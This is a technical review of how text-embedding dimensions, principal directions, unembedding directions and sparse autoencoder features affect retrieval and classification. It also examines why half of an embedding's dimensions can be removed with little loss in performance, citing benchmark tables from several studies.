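Elhage and colleagues stopped short of concluding that Adam causes the privileged basis. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter language model twice on short children's stories. With Adam, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. It stayed near zero with gradient descent and momentum, whose updates don't depend on how the coordinate axes are rotated, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

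This is strong evidence about one small language model. Text encoders have similar architectures, and developers train many of them with Adam or AdamW, so their output axes are probably not arbitrary either. But high kurtosis shows only that some coordinates take extreme values, not that an ordinary coordinate represents anything in particular. It is therefore a better reason to score E5-Mistral's 32 outlier dimensions individually than to score the other 4,064 that way.

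### Principal directions

Principal directions avoid the rotation problem. When the embeddings are rotated, the directions of greatest variance rotate with them, so removing the fifth principal direction has the same effect before and after the rotation. Because the directions are perpendicular, their contributions still sum to the dot product. However, the directions depend on the sample of texts, and when several have nearly equal variance, a slightly different sample can mix them.

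In *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, Raunak, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption that high-variance directions are useful and low-variance ones are noise. They used three sets of 300-dimensional word embeddings (GloVe, word2vec and fastText) and divided the principal components of each into a top, middle and bottom hundred. They then averaged the word vectors in each sentence and trained a logistic regression for each of nine tasks.

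The top hundred components held 53 to 75% of the variance and the bottom hundred only 9 to 15%. The top hundred usually performed better, but the middle hundred outperformed them in six of 27 comparisons, all with GloVe, and the bottom hundred did so in two. When Raunak and colleagues used one component at a time to predict two properties of sentence structure, the most accurate component for each property was in the bottom third. Variance was therefore informative about how useful a component was, but didn't determine it.

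Their results also contain a possible case of harm. On six of the nine tasks, fastText's top 100 principal components scored higher than all 300 dimensions, including 74.8% against 68.0% on question classification. On another task, they scored 10.6 points lower than the full embedding. Because PCA also subtracts the mean and changes the inputs to the classifier, the gains don't prove that the other 200 components were harmful.

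Low-variance directions looked more like noise in the six image-text models that Grzywaczewski and colleagues pruned. They set one variance threshold for all six, using the average of each model's image and text covariance matrices. Their accuracy test compares each image with the ImageNet class names and counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five most similar. SigLIP and SigLIP2 are image-text models similar to CLIP.

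| Model | Directions removed | Full embedding | Without low-variance directions | Without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 21 of 512 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 14 of 512 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 164 of 768 | 91.2% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 118 of 768 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | 185 of 768 | 88.0% | 88.0% | 85.2% |
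| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 405 of 1,024 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.9% |

The two kinds of removal differed most for SigLIP2 ViT-L/16, which lost 0.6 points without its low-variance directions and 5.1 without random ones. The random directions came from "the original basis", which suggests that they were coordinates. If so, the table directly compares the two units, and removing principal directions chosen for their low variance lowers performance much less than removing the same number of random coordinates.

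The comparison is uneven, though, because removing low-variance directions changes the embeddings much less than removing coordinates does. The threshold was about 0.025% of the total variance per direction, so the 164 directions removed from CLIP ViT-L/14 together held at most about 4% of it. On average, 164 of the 768 coordinates chosen at random would hold about 21%.

Some findings support calling these directions noise. In the largest CLIP and SigLIP2 models, they overlapped by more than 90% with the low-variance directions of individual ImageNet classes, so they weren't specific to a few subjects. Grzywaczewski and colleagues checked some of the images with the largest values along these directions in CLIP ViT-L/14, and most were placeholders for unavailable pictures. Removing the directions also raised the average cosine similarity between images and their captions, by 0.0009 for CLIP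 ViT-L/14 and 0.016 for SigLIP. That doesn't establish better matching, because similarity to the wrong captions may have risen too.

### Directions from a language model's output matrix

Another set of directions comes from a language model's weights, so finding it doesn't require a sample of embeddings. The model's output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives perpendicular directions in the embedding space, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them.

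In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used these directions to explain why language models make poor encoders without further training. When they multiplied text embeddings by the output matrix, the highest-scoring tokens were often common ones such as "the" or a comma, whatever the text was about. They then built a vector for an "average" token from word frequencies and removed one singular direction from it at a time. The scores of the 100 most frequent tokens changed most when they removed directions with the largest or smallest singular values.

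Wu and colleagues' method, EmbedFilter, discards both ends and keeps the middle, and it needs no training or relevance labels. They tested it on three language models with two prompts each, keeping a half, a quarter or an eighth of the dimensions. The average score over 49 MTEB datasets rose in all 18 cases, by 2.4 to 14.1%. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, whose average rose from 46.03 to 52.55 when half of its 896 dimensions were kept.

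The next table compares several ways of halving Qwen's embeddings, using the other prompt.

| What remains | Average on 49 datasets | Retrieval average |
|---|---|---|
| All 896 coordinates | 50.07 | 27.31 |
| A random half of the coordinates | 49.27 | 25.03 |
| Middle singular directions (EmbedFilter) | 54.57 | 34.73 |
| All but those with the largest singular values | 47.53 | 22.89 |
| All but those with the smallest singular values | 53.19 | 33.17 |
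| All but the middle ones | 47.13 | 22.47 |

Half of the embedding lowered the score as a group, but choosing coordinates at random didn't identify that half. Most of the gain came from removing the directions with the smallest singular values, while removing only those with the largest lowered the score. With this prompt, retrieval gained 7.4 points and classification only 1.1, as one would expect if the trained classifier could already discount much of the unwanted information.

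After filtering, a system can store only the 448 coordinates along the remaining directions. Because these directions are perpendicular, the coordinates give the same dot products as the full filtered vectors. Wu and colleagues say this preserves distances, which is true of distances between filtered embeddings. Filtering does change the distances between the original embeddings, and the scores couldn't improve if it didn't.

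A singular direction, used as the unit of attribution, can be interpreted through the tokens whose scores it affects. But using it requires access to the output matrix, and knowing that a direction affects frequent tokens doesn't reveal everything it represents. These models also had no contrastive training as encoders. Such training may already suppress the same directions, so the gains may not carry over to E5 or MPNet. For Mistral, one of the three models, Wu and colleagues also shifted the range of directions they kept, and this extra choice may have favoured the method.

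### Sparse autoencoder features

Coordinates, principal directions and singular directions can never outnumber the dimensions of the embedding. A model may represent many more properties than that, along directions that are not perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder tries to find them. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each embedding x as

x ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ

where b is a fixed vector, each w is a learned direction, and m is much larger than the number of dimensions. The activations z are zero or positive, and only a limited number are nonzero for any one text. Each pair of an activation and its direction is a feature.

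In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained such features on embeddings of medical texts and ranked passages by the cosine between their activations and the query's. For a query about how kidney stones affect quality of life, the next table shows the length-normalised activations of the four features that most separated a relevant passage from an irrelevant one. The last column is the query's activation times the difference between the two passages' activations.

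| Feature | Query | Relevant passage | Irrelevant passage | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.317 | +0.114 |
| Kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.340 | +0.073 |
| Kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.270 | −0.049 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0.000 | +0.031 |

The feature for kidney disease worked against the right answer because almost any passage about kidneys can activate it. A reader could not learn this from a table of coordinates. The labels are imperfect, since a feature called "pandemic impact" has no obvious connection to this query. Still, the features were easier to interpret than the original coordinates on all six datasets. Five medical experts saw only the descriptions of 30 features, chosen from the 60 that had scored best. Together, they correctly predicted whether the feature would be active for 27 of 30 passages.

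The activations are a new embedding, however, and they produce a different ranking from the original. With 64 active features, they raised the nDCG@10 of BGE, a general text encoder, from 0.531 to 0.571 on the collection used for training, but lowered it from 0.382 to 0.319 on NFCorpus. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) measured how rebuilding embeddings in their original space affected mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the rank of the first relevant result. The score fell from 0.411 to 0.328 with 32 active features and to 0.371 with 128. Using more active features preserved the ranking better but made the features harder to interpret. A language model asked to pick out the passage unrelated to a feature succeeded 86% of the time with 32 active features and 76% with 128.

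A removal test therefore has to separate the effect of removing a feature from the effect of rebuilding the embedding. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, did this for features that encode a text's language. For each language, they found the features active in at least 99.9% of its texts and removed them from multilingual E5-large embeddings. They then searched collections in which each relevant passage existed in six or ten languages.

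| Embedding | nDCG@20, Belebele (10 languages) | nDCG@20, XQuAD (6 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.536 | 0.714 |
| Leading principal components removed | 0.539 | 0.716 |
| Rebuilt from all active features | 0.541 | 0.720 |
| Rebuilt without language features | 0.653 | 0.861 |

Rebuilding alone made little difference, so nearly all of the gain came from removing the features. For Chinese queries on Belebele, nDCG@20 rose from 0.340 to 0.695, and irrelevant Chinese passages in the top 20 fell from an average of 17.0 to 5.3. For Russian queries, nDCG@20 rose only from 0.274 to 0.277. Kim and colleagues chose the features using language labels rather than retrieval scores, so the gain doesn't come from selecting features that were already known to lower those scores.

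It is less clear that the features were the right unit. About 3,450 of the autoencoder's 262,144 features were active per text, more than three times the number of coordinates they replaced (1,024). Features that are active in nearly every text of a language may also add up to a roughly fixed vector for that language. If so, subtracting each language's average embedding might work just as well. The main comparison doesn't include this or any other method that uses language labels, such as LEACE.

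### Comparing units on the same task

The units differ in what they need and in whether their contributions add up.

| Unit | What it requires | Do contributions add up to the dot product? | Does rotating the embeddings change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | nothing further | yes | yes |
| Principal direction | a sample of embeddings | yes | no |
| Singular direction of the output matrix | a language model's weights | yes | no, if the matrix rotates too |
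| Sparse autoencoder feature | a large sample and further training | no | possibly, through training |

The contributions of individual features don't sum to the similarity between two texts, because the features' directions overlap. Suppose a query contains only one feature and a document only another, each with an activation of 1, and their directions have a dot product of 0.3. The texts then have a similarity of 0.3, which can't be assigned to either feature alone. Bouchacourt and Brison avoid this by comparing activations directly, but they then explain a different retriever from the original. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly notes that features can be useful in a retriever without revealing what the original model computes.

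A direction defined by labels, such as the language and source directions that Fan and colleagues erased, has the clearest meaning. But it accounts for only one known property and leaves the rest of the embedding undivided.

Kiepura and colleagues compared several units on the same documents. They trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings from multilingual E5-small and chose the 32 features most closely associated with clusters in the data. They used LEACE to remove all linear information about the embeddings' positions along those 32 directions. As controls, they did the same with random features and with random directions unrelated to the autoencoder. They also removed enough leading principal components, 22 or 23, to change the embeddings by about as much as removing the chosen features did.

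| Basis of the removal | Recall@10, Swiss cases in three languages | Recall@10, US cases from three sources |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.492 | 0.626 |
| 32 chosen features | 0.914 | 0.774 |
| 32 random features | 0.909 | 0.772 |
| 32 random directions | 0.923 | 0.771 |
| Leading principal components | 0.882 | 0.774 |
| Language or source labels | 0.969 | 0.800 |

Random directions improved retrieval recall as much as the chosen features did, although the features hid the language better from a linear classifier (an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.82 for random directions). Recall was probably similar because LEACE multiplies the chosen directions by the covariance matrix before removing them, which tilts them towards the leading principal components. When Kiepura and colleagues removed the features' own directions from the Swiss embeddings, a classifier could still identify the language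 almost perfectly.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar result in language models, where autoencoders with frozen random components isolated concepts about as accurately as fully trained ones. An improvement from removing features is therefore weak evidence that those particular features were responsible, unless removing random directions in the same way helps less.

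## Why half the dimensions can be removed at small cost

Takeshita and colleagues looked for degrading dimensions to explain an earlier finding that six text encoders did almost as well after losing a random half of their coordinates.

### What a random half retains

Takeshita and colleagues ran the experiment on 14 retrieval datasets from BEIR and 12 classification datasets from MTEB. For each percentage of coordinates they deleted, they drew ten random selections, and the results varied little between selections. The table compares random deletion with PCA by relative performance, which is the score at half size as a percentage of the score at full size. E5-Mistral's retrieval figures come from NanoBEIR.

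| Encoder | BEIR, random half | BEIR, PCA | MTEB, random half | MTEB, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet (base) | 97.7% | 99.4% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| Contriever | 87.3% | 77.3% | 95.4% | 98.5% |
| E5 (large) | 95.9% | 90.6% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| E5-Mistral | 99.6% | 100.6% | 98.2% | 100.4% |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 94.6% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Sentence-T5 (base) | 95.9% | 100.2% | 97.8% | 99.9% |

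Removing a random half of the dimensions preserved more than 94% of the full score in eleven of twelve cases. The exception was Contriever, which lost 12.7% on BEIR, more than the "less than 10%" in the paper's abstract. Removing dimensions from the end of the vector gave similar curves. E5-Mistral kept 90% of its NanoBEIR score with only about the first 410 of its 4,096 dimensions.

Rankings can change noticeably even when the score barely does. For every encoder, the rank correlation between document rankings from the full and halved embeddings was above 0.8 but below 1. *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* reports a larger change among nearest neighbours. When PCA cut a MiniLM encoder's embeddings from 384 dimensions to 256, sentences kept on average only 72% of their ten nearest neighbours.

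### Classification survives more truncation than retrieval

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, removed a much larger share of the dimensions. They studied encoders that take an instruction or prefix describing the task, and kept only the first coordinates of each embedding. Keeping randomly selected coordinates instead gave similar results.

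Their most robust encoder was gte-Qwen2, which has 3,584 dimensions. Its classification score barely fell when they kept only eight dimensions. With two, it scored 76.34, while E5-large scored 75.69 with all 1,024. In clustering, gte-Qwen2 lost about 0.8 points at 128 dimensions and E5-large lost about 13. Retrieval scores fell more steadily for all the encoders, although gte-Qwen2 lost only about 1.5 points at 512 dimensions. The retrieval tests used reduced collections, with 250 difficult wrong documents gathered for each query.

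Later studies also found that removing dimensions lowers retrieval scores more than classification scores. In *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) report that gte-Qwen2's classification, clustering and sentence-similarity scores barely change down to 256 dimensions, while its retrieval score is already lower at 1,024. *Beyond Multilingual Averages* (2026) found the same difference between retrieval and classification in Portuguese. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) reports that five encoders kept 94 to 98% of their nDCG@10 in patent search at 512 dimensions and at least 88% at 256.

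Removing dimensions probably harms classification less than search because a classifier can learn new weights for the remaining coordinates, and it needs little more than one good direction to tell positive reviews from negative ones. A search system has to rank one document above thousands of others, on any subject, using a fixed formula.

Relative performance also exaggerates the robustness of classification, because a useless embedding doesn't score zero. On a task with two equally common classes, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% keeps 78% of the score but only half of the advantage over guessing. A fairer figure subtracts the chance score first:

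(truncated score − chance) / (full score − chance)

Four of Tsukagoshi and Sasano's five classification datasets have two classes, and the fifth has five star ratings, so guessing would score 44 on average. The score of 76.34 from two coordinates is about 32 points above that. Over the twelve datasets that Takeshita and colleagues used, guessing would average about 24%. Subtracting this from the scores before and after halving lowers the share of performance retained from 96.6% to about 95% for MPNet and from 95.4% to about 93% for Contriever. Halving the dimensions still reduces performance only a little, but somewhat more than the published percentages suggest.

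### Matryoshka training

Some developers train encoders specifically for truncation. Matryoshka Representation Learning, named after Russian nesting dolls, applies the training loss to several prefixes of the embedding at once and adds up the results:

L = c₁ L(first 64 coordinates) + c₂ L(first 128) + … + c₅ L(all 768)

The weights c are constants, and developers choose the prefix sizes before training. The method gives the coordinates a meaningful order, which the ordinary contrastive loss does not. Recent encoders such as Qwen3-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma use this method.

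In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita and colleagues measured the benefit by training five pretrained language models twice, once with the extra loss terms and once without. The ordinary version scored higher in almost every comparison until they had deleted about 80% of the coordinates. Beyond that point, the Matryoshka version did increasingly better. They also compared eight public encoders, four of each kind, and saw no difference in robustness among the larger ones at any level of truncation. The matched pairs are better evidence because the public encoders also differ in many other ways, but the models in those pairs are all small and were trained on one collection of sentence pairs.

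Matryoshka training appears to put more information into the first coordinates. Their values varied much more in the Matryoshka versions of the matched pairs. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) tested three Matryoshka encoders by checking whether a text's nearest neighbours belong to the same fine-grained topic. Keeping the first coordinates worked better than keeping the same number from a shuffled or reversed vector, and the advantage was largest when few coordinates were kept.

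Half the dimensions can therefore be removed with little loss in performance, without any special training. This may be because the removed half includes harmful dimensions as well as useful ones, because the dimensions contain overlapping information, or because a random half is a good sample of the whole.

### Cancellation

Takeshita and colleagues favour cancellation, in which the gains from losing degrading dimensions offset most of the damage from losing improving ones.

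The number of degrading dimensions in MPNet doesn't predict the effect of removing half its dimensions. MPNet has 768 dimensions, and its NanoBEIR score rose when any one of 595 of them was removed. A random half therefore contains about 298 degrading dimensions and 85 improving ones. If all the effects were equally large and added up, removing that half would improve retrieval considerably. Instead, MPNet's BEIR score fell by 2.3%. The benchmarks differ in size, but both scores are averages over much the same datasets.

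The two results could both hold if improving dimensions have larger effects than degrading ones. MPNet scores about 0.576 on NanoBEIR, so a 2.3% loss there would be 0.013. If each degrading dimension lowers the score by 0.0001, each improving dimension would have to raise it by about 0.0005 on average for the removal of a random half to lose 0.013. That is possible, given the range of the single-deletion scores. But adding up the effects this way also implies that deleting the entire vector would lower the score by only 4.6%, when it would in fact remove nearly all of it.

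This problem isn't limited to MPNet. If each dimension made a fixed contribution and the contributions added up, a random half of the dimensions would on average contribute half of the total, no matter how many contributions were negative. An embedding with no dimensions scores close to zero in retrieval, so removing half of them would lower the score by about half. The actual losses are mostly below 6%. Most dimensions must therefore add much less when the others are present than they would in a smaller set, and cancellation between positive and negative contributions doesn't explain this alone.

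If cancellation explains the small loss, encoders with more degrading dimensions should also lose less performance when half their dimensions are removed. Across the six encoders, the correlation between the share of degrading dimensions on NanoBEIR and relative performance at half size on BEIR is almost zero. For classification it is −0.23, which is opposite to the prediction. Six encoders are too few to settle the question, but Contriever has the largest share of degrading dimensions in classification and the second largest in retrieval, and it loses the most or nearly the most on both.

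E5-Mistral is the best case for cancellation, because its 32 outlier dimensions lower its retrieval score. Takeshita and colleagues suggest that harmful outliers may explain why the model does so well with a tenth of its coordinates, but the outliers can explain only part of this result. Deleting them alone raised nDCG@10 from about 0.626 to 0.651. With only a tenth of its coordinates, the model scores about 0.563, which is 90% of the full vector's score and still 86% of the score without the outliers.

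### Redundancy

If dimensions carry much of the same information, deleting some of them loses little. Takeshita and colleagues looked for two forms of redundancy. One is anisotropy, in which embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others and crowd into a narrow cone. The other is dimensional collapse, which they measured by the correlations between coordinates.

They trained BERT and T5 contrastively and saved checkpoints. As training went on, retrieval improved, the embeddings spread out and the correlations between dimensions weakened. If redundancy protects embeddings from truncation, later checkpoints should lose more performance when their embeddings are cut in half. The table gives the correlation of each measure with relative performance at half size on NanoBEIR. The uniformity loss is lower when embeddings are spread more evenly, and IsoScore runs from 0 to 1, where 1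 means equal variance in all directions.

| Measure | Sign expected if redundancy protects | T5 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity loss | positive | 0.36 | −0.35 |
| IsoScore | negative | −0.47 | 0.39 |
| Mean correlation between dimensions | positive | 0.45 | −0.30 |

All three signs fit the redundancy explanation for T5 but contradict it for BERT. Takeshita and colleagues conclude that neither property accounts for the robustness. However, the test covered little variation. T5's IsoScore stayed between about 0.07 and 0.08 and its mean correlation between about 0.09 and 0.095, and the checkpoints of one training run resemble one another.

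Tsukagoshi and Sasano studied a much wider range of embeddings and reached the opposite conclusion. They embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts under different task prompts and estimated the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of dimensions needed to describe how the points are arranged locally. Their estimator, TwoNN, compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest.

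| Encoder and prompt | Intrinsic dimension | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2, clustering | 10.8 | 0.006 |
| gte-Qwen2, classification | 22.0 | 0.005 |
| gte-Qwen2, retrieval queries | 31.9 | 0.078 |
| gte-Qwen2, sentence similarity | 38.5 | 0.078 |
| E5-large, queries | 42.4 | 0.202 |

Prompts for classification and clustering gave lower intrinsic dimensions and far lower IsoScores, and scores on those tasks fell least after truncation. This comparison between tasks is confounded, because truncation would hurt retrieval more even if the embeddings were the same. On clustering alone, gte-Qwen2 had a lower intrinsic dimension than E5-large and lost far less at 128 dimensions, but the two encoders also differ in size and training. Intrinsic dimension also doesn't fully predict the loss, since gte-Qwen2's scores fell less on classification than on clustering even though its intrinsic dimension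 was higher for classification.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different conditions. Takeshita and colleagues compared similar checkpoints with their embeddings cut in half, which left little performance loss to explain. Tsukagoshi and Sasano compared embeddings whose IsoScores differed more than tenfold, and cut some to less than 1% of their length.

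Weak correlations between pairs of dimensions also don't rule out redundancy. If 768 coordinates are each a random weighted sum of the same 40 independent numbers, the typical correlation between two of them is only about 0.13 in absolute value. Yet almost any 40 of the coordinates determine the other 728 exactly, so a classifier trained on enough data could do without most of them. Real embeddings may not be this simple, because a curved surface with an intrinsic dimension of 40 can extend in many more than 40 directions.

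Image models behave similarly. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on random subsets of the 2,048 outputs of ResNet50, an image network. Classifiers using a random fifth of the outputs came within 5% of the full accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. On a dataset with 102 kinds of flower, they could discard only a fifth of the outputs before accuracy fell below 90% of its full value. The losses were mainly in a few classes, so average accuracy understates the loss for those classes.

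Nanda and colleagues found that training methods that discourage neurons from duplicating each other hardly changed the network's robustness to removing dimensions, which again suggests that pairwise correlation is the wrong thing to measure. Width mattered a great deal. When they retrained the network with only eight outputs, it needed more than 90% of them. They conclude that such redundancy may be unavoidable in a wide enough layer.

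### A random half as a sample

Width matters because the dimensions that remain after removal act as a sample. A dot product is a sum of n terms, one for each dimension, and doubling the total of a random half of them gives an estimate of the full sum. Doubling every score doesn't change the ranking, so a search system can skip that step.

The error of this estimate is the total of the kept terms minus the total of the deleted ones. To see how large it is, let q and d have length one and a cosine of ρ, and let their coordinates look like independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/n. Each term qᵢdᵢ then has a variance of (1 + ρ²)/n², and the error has a standard deviation of

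√((1 + ρ²)/n)

At a cosine of 0.5, the error is about 0.04 for 768 dimensions and 0.017 for 4,096. Recomputing the cosine from the shortened vectors reduces it to (1 − ρ²)/√n, or 0.027 and 0.012. No coordinate in this model is harmful or even different from the others, yet removing half of them changes the similarities only slightly.

The ranking of two documents depends on the gap between their scores. If the documents have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, the truncation errors in their scores are largely the same. The squared distance between the documents is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, and when half of the n dimensions are kept, the error in the gap has a standard deviation of about √(0.4/n), which is 0.023 for 768 dimensions. Keeping only a tenth of the dimensions triples this standard deviation. The table shows how often the truncated dot products preserve the documents' original order.

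| Gap in the full embedding | Half of 768 | Half of 4,096 | A tenth of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 81% | 98% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 84% | 63% |

Removing half the dimensions mostly reorders documents whose scores were nearly tied, while leaving clear differences in place. This reordering has little effect on performance, because it moves some relevant documents up and others down. It is consistent with the rank correlations and with how readily the nearest neighbours change, since the tenth and eleventh are often almost equally close.

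Under the sampling argument, halving an embedding should cause only a small loss, and a smaller one for longer vectors. Results for most of the encoders fit this. Paraphrase-MiniLM, with 384 dimensions, kept 94.6% of its retrieval performance, and E5-Mistral, with 4,096, kept 99.6%. Contriever is the exception, since it has as many dimensions as MPNet but lost over five times as much. It may have smaller gaps between relevant and irrelevant documents, or its information may be spread less evenly across dimensions, but Takeshita and colleagues report neither.

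The critical assumption is that similarity is spread evenly across coordinates. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020), a survey of algorithms that use random sampling, explains that uniform sampling of coordinates works well when coherence is low, meaning that no small group of coordinates carries much of the vectors, and gets worse as coherence rises. If a single coordinate supplied half of every similarity, keeping a random half of the coordinates would drop it half the time. A roughly even spread is plausible for most encoders after contrastive training, but not for E5-Mistral, because of its outliers.

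Sampling does not fully explain some results. If it did, the number of original dimensions should hardly matter once the number kept is fixed. But at 64 dimensions in *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings*, Octen-8B kept 80.4% of its score and Nemotron-1B only 62.5%, and encoders with 4,096 dimensions generally did better than those with 2,048 to 2,560. In ResNet50, randomly chosen outputs also worked much better than the same number of random mixtures of all the outputs, although mixtures should sample evenly spread information just as well. ResNet50's own coordinates evidently have some useful structure.

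Sampling and redundancy are compatible explanations. If two random halves of the dimensions both approximate the full dot product, they must largely agree with each other, so they contain much of the same information. The margin model for retrieval assumed that every term had its own independent error. Under that assumption, halving the dimensions would divide the signal-to-noise ratio by √2, and an encoder that put 90% of document pairs in the right order would then manage only 82%. The much smaller losses seen in retrieval suggest that an encoder's errors are mostly shared across its coordinates, so that deleting any random half leaves those errors in place, along with most of the signal.

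### Halved language-model states

Takeshita and colleagues also removed half the dimensions from the final hidden states of two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and deleted the matching half of each output matrix. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, SQuAD 2.0 consists of questions about short passages, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Task | Model | Full state | Without the first half | Without the last half |
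|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama | 0.681 | 0.580 | 0.586 |
| MMLU | Qwen | 0.718 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama | 51.87 | 50.07 | 50.07 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Qwen | 50.12 | 50.07 | 50.07 |
| GSM8K | Llama | 0.764 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| GSM8K | Qwen | 0.766 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

The relative scores on SQuAD 2.0, 96.5% for Llama and 99.9% for Qwen, are less impressive than they look, because a system can score 50.07 by declaring every question unanswerable. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added questions that the passage doesn't answer, for which the correct response is to abstain. These make up 5,945 of the 11,873 questions in the development set, or 50.07%.

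This figure is the lowest score the scoring method can give. Takeshita and colleagues report "best exact", which Hugging Face's *Metric Card for SQuAD v2* defines as the best exact-match score over different thresholds for abstaining. In TensorFlow's *Evaluation script for SQuAD version 2.0*, the search starts from the score for abstaining on every question and replaces it only if another threshold does better. A model that produced nonsense would therefore also score 50.07. The full Qwen beat this minimum by only about six questions, so the task can't measure how halving affects it. The full Llama beat the minimum by 1.8 points, and halving removed that entire lead.

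Takeshita and colleagues count three of six tasks on which both models kept more than 80% of their scores: SQuAD 2.0, HellaSwag and MMLU. The published HellaSwag figures only repeat those for MMLU. On MMLU, guessing among the four options scores 0.25. Qwen kept 98% of its margin over guessing, and Llama kept about 77%.

GSM8K, where halving the dimensions eliminated almost all of the performance, differs from MMLU in two ways that fit the sampling argument. On a multiple-choice question, the model compares only a few options, so a moderate error in their scores often leaves the best one on top. To write out a solution, it must choose each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, and any of them can score above the right one. The errors also accumulate, because every token becomes part of the input for the next. If each choice had a 97% chance of staying the same after halving, a 100-token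 solution would stay the same about 5% of the time. Counting how often the full and halved models choose the same next token, given the same preceding text, would separate the damage to single choices from its accumulation.

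## What harmful dimensions show about how features are used and understood

Takeshita and colleagues take degrading dimensions as a sign that text encoders have room to improve. They don't set out the reasoning step by step, but it comes down to this:

1. Removing certain dimensions raises an encoder's score.
2. The rise also appears on new data.
3. An encoder that used its dimensions well would never gain from losing one.
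4. So there is performance to recover by making encoders use their dimensions better.

The best evidence for this argument is that E5-Mistral improved when the researchers deleted outlier dimensions they had chosen without relevance labels. Deletion is a crude form of reweighting that sets some weights to zero, so if deletion helps, the best possible weights must help at least as much on the same queries.

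The first step is true of the published scores. The second is still open for the hundreds of small effects, and not everyone would call changes that small gains. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Ovis-Embedding*) compressed the embeddings of a model for text, images, video and audio from 2,048 dimensions to 1,024. Scores then rose on three of six groups of tasks, by up to 0.32 points out of 100, but they interpreted this as no measurable change. The effects of single deletions on classification were all smaller than 0.32 points.

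### Why a good encoder can gain from a removal

The third step fails for an encoder that serves several tasks through the same fixed similarity. Suppose training can set only one scale s for a coordinate, and the loss is (1 − s)² on one task, such as finding duplicate questions, and s² on another, such as fact checking. The average loss is lowest at s = ½, where each task has a loss of ¼. Deleting the coordinate (s = 0) lowers the fact-checking loss to zero but raises the other to 1, so the average doubles from ¼ to ½. The coordinate therefore counts as degrading on a fact-checking benchmark, even though its scale is the best one for the two tasks together.

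The finding that no dimension is degrading on all 13 NanoBEIR datasets fits this picture, although labels assigned by chance would fit it too.

If each task had its own ideal readout, the tasks would no longer conflict over a dimension, because each readout could rescale it as needed. A lasting improvement from removing a dimension therefore shows only that the encoder and readout together are suboptimal for that task. It doesn't show which of them causes the problem, or that the encoder could have done better overall.

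### Encoder faults and readout faults

A readout fault is one that a different readout could correct using the same embeddings, whereas an encoder fault remains even with the best readout, because the embeddings lack the information or hold it in a form the readout can't separate. One can tell them apart by freezing the encoder and training a new readout.

Researchers have done this most thoroughly with image classifiers that rely on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to its meaning. The Waterbirds benchmark consists of birds pasted onto landscapes. In its training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird over land. A network can score well on average by using the background, but it then fails on waterbirds over land.

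Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks in the usual way, discarded the last layer, and fitted a new one by logistic regression on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table gives the percent accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy and the average accuracy, which weights groups by their share of the training data.

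| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

A network that had never seen a bird on a mismatched background still learned the features of the birds. It scored 38.4% on its worst group in ordinary test images, but 94% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. They attribute the low score to the weights placed on the features rather than to the features themselves. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets because the background predicts the label in the usual mix of images, so a feature can badly hurt one group and still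 help overall.

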